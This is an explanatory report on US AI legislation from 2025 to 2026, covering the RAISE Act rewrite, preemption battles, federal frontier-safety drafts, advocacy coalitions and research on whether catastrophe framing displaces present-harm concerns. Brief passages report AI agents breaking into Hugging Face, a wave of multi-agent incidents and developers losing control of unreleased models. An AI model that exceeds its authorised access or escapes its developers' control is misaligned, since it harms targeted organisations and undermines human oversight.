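Dance/NYC, which serves the city's dance workers, asked its members on November 13 to write to Hochul. Its *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) said that dance workers needed protection from the "theft and replacement" of their creative labor. The RAISE Act protected against neither, but Dance/NYC hoped it would lay the groundwork for stronger protections later. The group also told members that the bill protected whistleblowers and required outside audits, but the bill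 no longer did either. Its support is therefore better evidence of a general wish for AI regulation than of support for the specific provisions in the version awaiting Hochul's signature.

On November 17, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, signed a coalition letter arguing that the bill would supply "the basic protections that we failed to enact" when social media arrived (quoted in The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Child-safety groups had made the same case for SB 53 two months before. On December 14, Matthew Steves and Kate Francke argued in the Buffalo News that AI companies should be as accountable as students are (quoted in The Tech Oversight Project, *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push*, 2025). None of these named supporters was a civil-rights organization.

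### The parents' letter

On December 12, more than 150 New York parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill as passed. The Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether organized the letter (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Some of the signers had lost children to what they called "the harms of AI chatbots and social media".

The parents cited catastrophic risk and harm to children, but they argued mostly from distrust of the companies. They recognized that the bill was about extreme risks such as large-scale automated crime, and recalled that social media companies had often known what their products were doing to young people and "chose to do nothing". A company that hid such knowledge once might also hide a dangerous test result, and nobody outside the company would find out.

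They were less persuasive when they wrote that companies opposing transparency rules "are telling on themselves". Companies may also oppose a bill because they fear vague standards or lawsuits, the reasons the RAISE Act's opponents gave. Opposition may justify suspicion, but it doesn't show that a company has found something dangerous.

The parents also overstated what the bill would do for children. They said it would stop a company from releasing a model that "encourages self-harm in minors." A chatbot that drove a hundred teenagers to serious self-harm might conceivably have met the bill's definition, because the injuries did not all have to come from one incident, but a chatbot that did this to twenty would not have. Like the groups that wrote to Newsom about SB 53, the parents pointed out that companies were building frontier models into products children already used.

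Two other points in the letter did not help their cause. They praised the bill for relying on transparency "like California's newly enacted SB 53" the same week Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with SB 53's. They also assured her that the bill created no new bureaucracy, but a new state office became one of the main concessions legislators won from her.

### What the opponents argued

Eight trade associations and policy groups, joined by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, wrote to legislative leaders before the RAISE Act passed. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, they predicted that testing before release would slow the industry and hurt new companies. They expected developers to be liable for unforeseeable misuse, which they likened to blaming a carmaker for every accident. They also thought New York would end up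 regulating the whole country.

Part of their letter attacked provisions of an earlier draft that were not in the passed bill, including fines tied to a company's computing costs and number of employees, and annual audits. The passed bill held a developer responsible for someone else's misuse only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, the developer was a substantial factor in the harm, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. These conditions answer the comparison with carmakers, though courts would still have to decide what "reasonably" means.

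The signers also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-backed university computing project, if AI models were inherently dangerous. The question was fair, because exempting a dangerous university model doesn't make it safer. Lawmakers could still reasonably treat a public research project differently from a company racing its competitors.

The AI Alliance, which represents developers of open-source AI, objected to the bill on June 10. It argued that the bill would effectively ban the release of large open models in New York, because their developers cannot control what others do with them (AI Alliance, 2025). It also called computing power a bad measure of risk because small, efficient models were already competing with the largest. The rule on distilled models partly met this concern, but a company could still escape the bill by training a capable model cheaply from scratch.

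In their letters, neither the R Street coalition nor the AI Alliance accused the bill of neglecting present harms. The coalition came closest when it called the benefits "speculative" and recommended rules on "specific misuse of AI". But it did not mention discrimination, deepfakes or job loss, and it recommended enforcing existing laws rather than passing new ones for people already harmed. The AI Alliance warned that paperwork would distract developers from their "existing risk identification and mitigation".

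Industry groups continued to oppose the bill after it passed. On June 17, 2025, the trade association NetChoice asked Hochul to veto it, citing a "harmful patchwork" of state laws and misplaced liability (Hedger, 2025, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*). The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year. According to Transformer, it spent over $100,000 more on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills.

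### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can ask for changes to a bill that has already passed. If legislators agree, the governor signs the original, and they later make the changes by passing a second bill, called a chapter amendment. The Legislature sent Hochul the RAISE Act on December 9. That week, she proposed rewriting nearly all of it, according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* (Field, 2025).

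According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Governor Hochul's proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word. She treated it as her best offer, the sponsors would not accept it, and the talks seemed to have stalled. They reached a deal by December 19, and Hochul signed the bill that day, a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws.

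Governor Hochul wrote in her signing memo that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her objection resembles the AI Alliance's complaint about vague standards, but that doesn't show who persuaded her.

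Earlier that month, Hochul had visited SAG-AFTRA's New York office to sign two AI bills the union supported (SAG-AFTRA News, 2025, *These Protections Confront The Very Real And Immediate Risks*). The bills dealt with undisclosed AI performers in advertising and the use of dead people's likenesses (New York Law Journal, 2025). Newsom had done much the same shortly before he vetoed SB 1047.

### The passed and amended texts

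Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate (2026) and the New York State Assembly printed matching versions of the amending bill, which repealed the original and replaced it with new text.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | More than $100 million spent on computing power for frontier training | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
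| Distilled models | Covered if computing costs exceeded $5 million | No separate rule |
| Harm threshold | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Safety plan | Describes protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Describes in detail how the company handles the risk |
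| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, from large developers | Within 72 hours, from all frontier developers, for a narrower set of incidents |
| Models used internally | Mostly under the same rules as released models | Confidential risk summaries, usually every three months |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
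| Oversight | Attorney general and emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general can sue |

The legislators undid three parts of Hochul's proposal. They restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (SB 53 allows 15 days), kept the duty to report when a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and required more detail in safety plans. They also secured the new office, which can write rules, register large developers and charge them for oversight.

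In return, they accepted a 90 percent cut in penalties and the removal of the deployment ban and the spending test. The spending test would have covered companies with large training budgets and little revenue. Transformer cited former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as an example.

The parents had asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. The amended law dropped the deployment ban their letter emphasized and kept the 72-hour deadline, which the letter did not mention. It is therefore hard to credit the parents with the particular concessions legislators won, though their letter may have made it harder for Hochul to insist on her whole proposal. The amended law was also less likely to help them with chatbots, because it adopted SB 53's rule that the deaths or injuries must come from a single incident.

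Supporters nevertheless welcomed the result. The day after the signing, the Tech Oversight Project praised parents for pushing the bill "over the finish line" and did not mention the provisions it had lost. Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was not "the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes was right about reporting deadlines and oversight, but New York's law lacks SB 53's protections for some whistleblowers. The local industry group Tech:NYC (2025) was also pleased, because companies would face similar rules in New York and California.

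The narrower definition of an incident soon looked more important than it had in December. New York had adopted California's wording, which California officials said did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face. The original RAISE Act might have required one, since it covered a model acting on its own if that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it may be able to close some of the gap without another bill.

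### Preparing for enforcement

In May 2026, Gounardes introduced a bill to make large developers hire independent experts every year to check their compliance, which would restore a requirement from the RAISE Act's early drafts. *Require Outside AI Audits* lists it as still in committee.

On September 21, Hochul announced that the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) had its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company. She also said the state could look into an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The week before, Attorney General Letitia James's office had publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development, but the RAISE Act still does not protect them from retaliation.

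DIGIT opened registration for large developers on November 10, and a week later James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Companies must register by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. DIGIT will publish its first annual report in 2028, including anonymized information about safety incidents and any changes the office recommends.

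## Congress: the preemption fights and the 2026 safety bills

Under preemption, federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, while California and New York were working on their frontier bills, Congress twice considered blocking most state regulation of AI but dropped the idea both times. Unions, civil-rights organizations and catastrophic-risk groups all opposed it. In 2026, members of both parties tried to pair a narrower form of preemption with federal safety rules for frontier models, and the allies had to decide whether those rules were worth losing state laws.

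### One ban on many kinds of law

The first attempt at preemption was a clause in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states and cities, for ten years, from enforcing nearly any law regulating AI or automated decision software. *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate*, from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, quotes the clause and lists some of the laws at risk. Colorado, Washington and Virginia required tests or accuracy standards for facial recognition, and three states made campaigns disclose their use of AI in political ads.

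The clause did not distinguish between kinds of harm. Representative Doris Matsui of California opposed a later version in a letter that cited Tennessee's law on copies of a person's voice and likeness, New York City's law on hiring software and California's SB 53 (Matsui, 2025). Performers, job applicants and people afraid of AI-made pathogens would all have lost protections under the same ban. Each group could oppose it without caring about the other laws, which made this alliance easier to join than the one behind SB 1047, which required unions to support a bill that did little for their members.

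In the spring of 2025, present-harm advocates had more to lose because they had existing laws to defend. No state had yet enacted a frontier AI law, so catastrophic-risk advocates were defending the chance to pass one.

### The ten-year moratorium

On May 19, 2025, well over a hundred organizations asked House leaders to reject the clause. They included the unions SEIU, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and National Nurses United. The Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, and the National Organization for Women also signed, as did Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safety rules. They conceded in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget package, but said they were "united" on this one.

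Most of the letter's examples were present harms, such as chatbots holding sexual conversations with minors, biased health-care software and nonconsensual deepfakes. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the production of biological weapons came after a list of smaller abuses. DAIR signed the letter, although one of its engineers had called the 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype". Signing doesn't show that DAIR had changed its mind, because the letter was about state powers and its few words on bioweapons, near the end, committed DAIR to very little.

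Civil-rights groups also wrote separately to the Senate. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported on June 12 that more than 50 organizations, including the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union, had signed the Leadership Conference's letter. The groups based their case on discrimination and did not mention weapons or loss of control. They noted that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition were Black, and that software had unfairly steered landlords away from qualified Black and Latino renters. They wanted the Senate to remove the clause entirely because "it cannot be saved through edits".

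On June 18, the AFL-CIO (2025), the main American labor federation, and 32 other labor organizations, including SAG-AFTRA, sent senators a letter listing harms by occupation. It described secret algorithms setting nurses' schedules and patient assignments, warehouse employers monitoring workers in bathrooms, and generative AI taking performers' likenesses.

The unions also argued that it was hard to predict what AI would be capable of the next year, "let alone over the next 10 years". They did not mention catastrophe, but their reasoning was close to that of the catastrophic-risk advocates. Because the ban would last a decade, even groups concerned only with present harms had to think about systems that did not exist yet.

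Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then offered a five-year version. In a June 30 letter, the AFL-CIO (2025) called it "dangerously worse than the original version" and asked senators to vote for Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey's amendment to strike the clause. The Senate removed the clause on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

The coalition doesn't deserve all the credit for the lopsided vote. Axios had reported a backlash from both Republican and Democratic states, and the attorneys general of all 50 states had warned Congress about AI's harms to children. A senator could also have voted just to protect a home-state law.

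### The defense bill

In November, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. More than 200 organizations objected in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), which reused much of the May letter, including the passage on cyberattacks and bioweapons. SAG-AFTRA, the AI Now Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI, a catastrophic-risk group, signed this letter but not the May one. DAIR and Encode signed both.

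Liz Shuler (2025), the AFL-CIO's president, wrote separately the next day. She warned that work in most states "would come to a screeching halt" and asked Congress to follow the federation's principles, including privacy, training and protection of civil rights.

Some advocates feared that Congress would offer them something in exchange for accepting preemption. In a December letter posted by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition supported a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act but opposed trading it for preemption. The defense bill text released on December 7 did not include preemption. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws within days, but an order does not have the force of an act of Congress, and the industry still wanted legislation.

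### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered frontier safety, workforce training, education and research. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could be liable for up to $1 million for each day they violated its safety requirements. The draft had the same threshold for catastrophic risk as SB 53. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that outside auditors would examine these companies twice a year, which neither California nor New York required.

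In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate their use. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also override AB 2013, the training-data law that voice actors had asked Newsom to sign along with SB 1047.

The unions rejected the draft almost at once. Randi Weingarten of the AFT and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union said "Hard no" to the draft in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. ARI President Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake". Tech Times reported that a House Democratic commission on AI also rejected the draft within hours. Some opposition came from industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan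 AI regulation bill* (2026).

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it because it offered too little to justify overriding the states. He said state laws already did far more for child safety and consumers. A catastrophic-risk advocate was therefore opposing a federal frontier bill partly to protect state laws on present harms, though he might have responded differently if the frontier provisions had been stronger.

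On June 18, more than 100 groups published the fullest case against the draft, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signers included SEIU, the AFT, the AI Now Institute, the Latino civil-rights group UnidosUS and the Alliance for Secure AI. Encode did not sign, though it had signed both of the large letters in 2025. The signers agreed that the draft had "worthwhile provisions", including audit rules, but said Congress could pass them without a ban on state laws.

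The signers mainly argued that nobody can cleanly separate a model's development from its use. If a state bars a model from explaining how to make a bioweapon, generating sexual images of children or denying loans by race, the developer has to train it differently. A company could then argue that the state was regulating development. As evidence, the signers cited AB 1064, a California bill on chatbots and children, whose critics had complained it would force companies to change how they trained their models.

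This argument is convincing for laws about what a model will do. It is weaker for many employment laws, because no one has to retrain a model for an employer to tell applicants that software screened them. The signers also listed AB 1836, California's law on replicas of dead performers, among the laws at stake. That law restricts what producers may use, so the drafters could reasonably say it was safe from preemption. The signers answered that companies would sue anyway, and that a state attorney general with a small budget might drop even a winnable case.

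State lawmakers had sent a similar letter two days earlier, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) posted. The lawmakers said they wanted to protect children, workers, artists, families and consumers.

Scott Peters, a California Democrat, was one of the draft's six backers. In August 2024, he had signed the letter accusing SB 1047 of favoring "extreme misuse scenarios" over deepfakes and misinformation. Two years later, he helped release a bill that defines catastrophic risk, and no longer treated catastrophe as too speculative to regulate. He may have become more worried, or he may always have preferred a federal law, as many of SB 1047's opponents did.

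On July 23, Obernolte introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among five original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traced the bill to the June draft. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reported that it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its backers still wanted uniform national standards rather than rules that varied by state, so the separate bill did not end the dispute over preemption.

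### The Senate talks in September

The Senate began to consider AI safety legislation seriously after a summer of incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in early September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

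The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, described their proposal based on accounts from a Senate aide and lobbyists. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. If the government wanted to block a model it considered unsafe, the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Senators were still debating how much power to give the government.

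A duty to take reasonable steps resembles the "reasonable care" in SB 1047, which also barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Senators from both parties were therefore discussing ideas that Newsom had vetoed and that California and New York had since left out of their laws.

The Senate proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their laws on "certain risks" from AI models. If those risks were only catastrophic ones, state laws on deepfakes, hiring and chatbots would survive, along with most of what unions and civil-rights groups had been defending. These groups and catastrophic-risk advocates had a common interest in 2025 because the ban proposed then was broad. A narrow ban would leave catastrophic-risk advocates with more to lose than their allies.

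Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also wanted a vote on their bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted companies to build in a "kill switch" that a human could activate. But Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Speaker Mike Johnson did not intend to act before a recess that would last until after the November election. President Trump called talk of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the government already had the powers it needed.

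*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Trump administration relied on voluntary reviews of new models, and that in early September more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked it to publish the framework for those reviews. On September 19, *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (KFGO, 2026) described the Senate bill as still under negotiation. Ten days later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the election.

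### The letter of September 16

While the talks were still progressing, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about what the bill should contain. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) posted, they warned that leading AI models posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and Common Sense Media all signed it. The signers called existential risk only plausible, but their wording is far stronger than anything in the letters against preemption.

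The table roughly groups the organizations by main activity. Encode again counts as a youth group, though it would fit equally well in the first row, and Humans in Control is placed there based on its name.

| Kind of organization | Number | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk and AI safety | 7 | Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
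| Consumer protection, digital rights and technology accountability | 5 | Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Tech Oversight Project |
| Children, youth and families | 4 | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Encode, Institute for Family Studies |
| Democracy and government reform | 2 | Common Cause, Issue One |
| Other | 2 | Common Defense (veterans), Economic Security Project Action |

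The individuals included Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

The signers had three demands:

- The government, not AI companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models and their development, and companies should not be able to refuse.
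- Federal law should be a floor on which states can build.

The first demand goes beyond SB 53, which lets each company write its own safety framework. Several signers had helped pass SB 53, but a year later they told the Senate that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

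The second demand would restore a version of the outside audits that lawmakers had cut from SB 53. The third conflicted directly with the Senate proposal. Consumer and child-safety groups stood by it even though a narrow preemption clause might have spared the state laws they cared about most. The catastrophic-risk groups did not offer to drop it in exchange for federal standards.

Beyond their minimum demands, the signers listed other measures that "deserve Congress's attention", including whistleblower protections and "additional child chatbot safety requirements". In 2024, Lofgren had criticized SB 1047 for neglecting present harms. Now Common Sense Media, which campaigns for chatbot rules, was asking senators to address frontier models in this bill and chatbots separately. It did not rank chatbots as less important, since a bill on frontier risks is a poor place for a complete law on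 children. But if Congress passed only one AI bill, separate measures might be delayed for a long time.

### The missing unions and civil-rights groups

No union signed the letter, nor did any organization that works mainly on civil rights. None is known to have given a reason. The letter offered them little, because it did not mention jobs, workplace surveillance or discrimination, and it left whistleblower protections for later. The organizers also may not have asked them, or may have wanted signatures quickly while senators were negotiating.

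Both groups had told Congress separately what they wanted. In the spring, the AFL-CIO and its allies sent a letter about workers (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). They raised concerns about employers' use of AI and insisted that federal law be "a floor, not a ceiling". The Future of Life Institute, a leading catastrophic-risk group, added its name in May, after the letter had gone to Congress. The unions did not support the institute's priorities in return in September.

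At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, leaders of its affiliated unions demanded significant AI regulation. Shuler complained of "a dearth of leadership" from politicians on putting workers first, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

On July 16, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) asked the House Democratic commission on AI to make civil rights the basis of any comprehensive law. It wanted mandatory bias testing, privacy rules, liability for practices that disproportionately harm one group even without proof of intent, and no preemption language. The civil-rights groups and the September signers therefore still agreed in opposing preemption, but they wanted different laws. The letter came almost two months before Coxon's resignation, so it is weak evidence of what the civil-rights groups would have said about catastrophic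 risk in September.

### Why the language changed

The September signers attributed their new emphasis on catastrophe to "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts". The timing supports this explanation. Eight of the 20 organizations had also signed the June 18 letter against the Great American AI Act. That letter covered cyberattacks and weapons in one sentence, between deepfakes and biased hiring. Three months later, the same eight signed a text that opened with catastrophe. They were already working with catastrophic-risk groups in June, so the alliance alone can't explain the change.

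Hawley and Blumenthal, who were outside the coalition, also changed their language. They wrote to congressional leaders that the recent attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do.

But the two letters also had different purposes. The June signers were defending every kind of state AI law, so they needed a long list of harms, while the September signers were asking for a frontier bill. The drafters may have been different too. ARI posted the September letter, and catastrophic-risk groups made up a third of its organizational signers, so those groups probably had a large part in the wording. Common Cause or Consumer Reports might have described the danger more cautiously in its own letter.

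A petition by the youth coalition Design It For Us, *Tell Congress*, is better evidence that at least one partner had adopted the concern. In it, the coalition warns that companies are racing to automate AI research "with little care for the consequences". It asks for auditors inside the companies and for regulators with the power to block dangerous models. The group's letter joining the SB 53 campaign in 2025 was about social media, but its petition relies on loss of control and hacking.

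Past coalition work probably explains the choice of organizations. Twelve of the 20 had signed at least one of the three large letters against preemption in 2025 and 2026. When the incidents made frontier risk urgent, ARI and its allies already knew which consumer and child-safety groups might join them.

Some progressives rejected the new alarm. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called it "mass panic" and asked why the government didn't use existing laws. They suspected that the companies wanted to slow down for financial reasons, and that a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to let leading firms coordinate would amount to a cartel. This is a new version of the 2023 claim that talk of catastrophe serves the industry. It is a good reason to doubt plans that let companies police themselves, but the September signers shared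 that doubt and asked for public standards because of it.

### The Guardrails groups and the election

Unions did join tech employees and parents that year in launching a different effort, the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. It launched on June 18, the day of the big letter against the Great American AI Act. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, named the Democratic organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix as the group's founders and reported that it had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million.

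Its main opponent, Leading the Future, had more than $100 million at that point, from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. By October it had raised more than $140 million (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Brockman had recently withdrawn a $25 million donation after pressure from tech workers. That was five times what the Guardrails Alliance had started with, so the workers may have done more by pressuring Brockman than by giving money.

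On October 7, the alliance announced its first general-election spending, $1.2 million on digital and streaming ads against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. Two were Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona. The third was Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whose opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was a democratic socialist. The alliance was therefore willing to attack a Democrat, though the Gomez race may also have appealed to progressives for reasons unrelated to AI.

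Donors to the Guardrails Alliance could agree that candidates should not depend on the AI industry's money and still have different reasons for giving. A union might want rules on layoffs, a parent might be worried about chatbots, and an engineer might be worried about what a laboratory was building. The union money in the alliance is therefore not evidence that unions had come to share the September letter's view of existential risk.

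Guardrails Action, apparently the alliance's advocacy arm, had signed the June letter against preemption. On the day of the ad announcement, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group had also written to politicians, warning of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. Its allies had $1.2 million for three races, so they could carry out that threat against only a few of those politicians.

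## Whether frontier bills came at the expense of bills on present harms

Advocates who wanted lawmakers to address present harms first often argued that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from those harms and so leads to fewer laws on them. If they were right, people who read about human extinction should worry less about biased software or lost jobs, and California should have passed fewer laws on such matters while it was working on SB 1047 and SB 53. Survey experiments give little support to the first prediction. The second is harder to test because we can't know what California would have passed without the frontier bills. But it passed many laws on present harms in the same years, and there are better explanations for why most of the other present-harm bills failed.

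### What happens when people read about catastrophe

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They recruited 3,000 people in February 2024, 3,000 in May and 4,800 in June, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

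Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not tone. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

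Reading headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
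| Their impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the February result was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it was the opposite of the effect the objection implies. People in the June experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

The drop of 0.42 in May supports the objection, and its corrected P value of 0.051 is too close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 to dismiss the result on that ground alone. But the June experiment, which repeated the question with more people and had each of them rate every statement instead of one picked at random, found a small rise. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

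The paper's title is therefore somewhat too strong. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

Reading five headlines once is also weaker exposure than the years of coverage critics worry about. Participants could rate themselves very worried about everything, whereas a legislative committee can't spend the same hour on two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented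 harms less visible.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary that cites the experiments, acknowledges that one worry sometimes distracts from another but advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are generally false. Its title claims more than the experiments show. If worries about AI reinforced each other, reading about extinction should have made people more concerned about bias and job loss, but this clearly happened on only one measure in one experiment.

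*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find which ones get the public to care about governing AI. It reported that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and argued that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting mobilization. The paper doesn't test whether frontier bills displaced bills on present harms, but it gives catastrophic-risk advocates a self-interested reason to keep attention on those harms.

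Talk of catastrophe could also do damage through the companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the argument that such talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from real harms. Each step needs its own evidence. The paper offers a simpler account of the first, in which ChatGPT drew in the investment and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. It takes more seriously the possibility that executives distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation, but questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

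### What became of Wiener's nine bills

In his August 2024 response to Lofgren's charge that SB 1047 neglected present harms, Wiener listed nine other AI bills, five of which became law that fall.

| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1836 | Replicas of dead performers | Signed |
| AB 1856 | Sexual deepfakes | Failed in committee; a similar bill, SB 926, became law |
| AB 2355 | AI in political advertisements | Signed |
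| AB 2655 | Deceptive election content on large platforms | Signed; a federal judge struck it down in 2025 |
| AB 2839 | Distribution of deceptive election material | Signed; a federal judge struck it down in 2025 |
| AB 2930 | Discrimination by automated decision tools | Did not pass |
| AB 3211 | Watermarks and disclosure for AI-generated content | Did not pass |
| SB 933 | AI-generated child sexual abuse images | Failed in committee; a similar bill, AB 1831, became law |
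| SB 942 | Tools for identifying AI-generated content | Signed |

The two bills that failed in committee had duplicates that became law, so their failure is weaker evidence of displacement than it first appears. AB 1856 and SB 933 both died on August 15, 2024 (CalMatters' *AB 1856*, 2024; CalMatters' *SB 933*, 2024), the same day the Assembly Appropriations Committee sent SB 1047 to the floor. The duplicates were SB 926 and AB 1831. SB 926, by Senator Aisha Wahab, who also wrote SB 933, made it a crime to distribute sexual deepfakes and became law on September 19 (CalMatters' *SB 926*, 2024). AB 1831 extended the law on child sexual abuse images to those made with AI and became law on September 29 (CalMatters' *AB 1831*, 2024), the day Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

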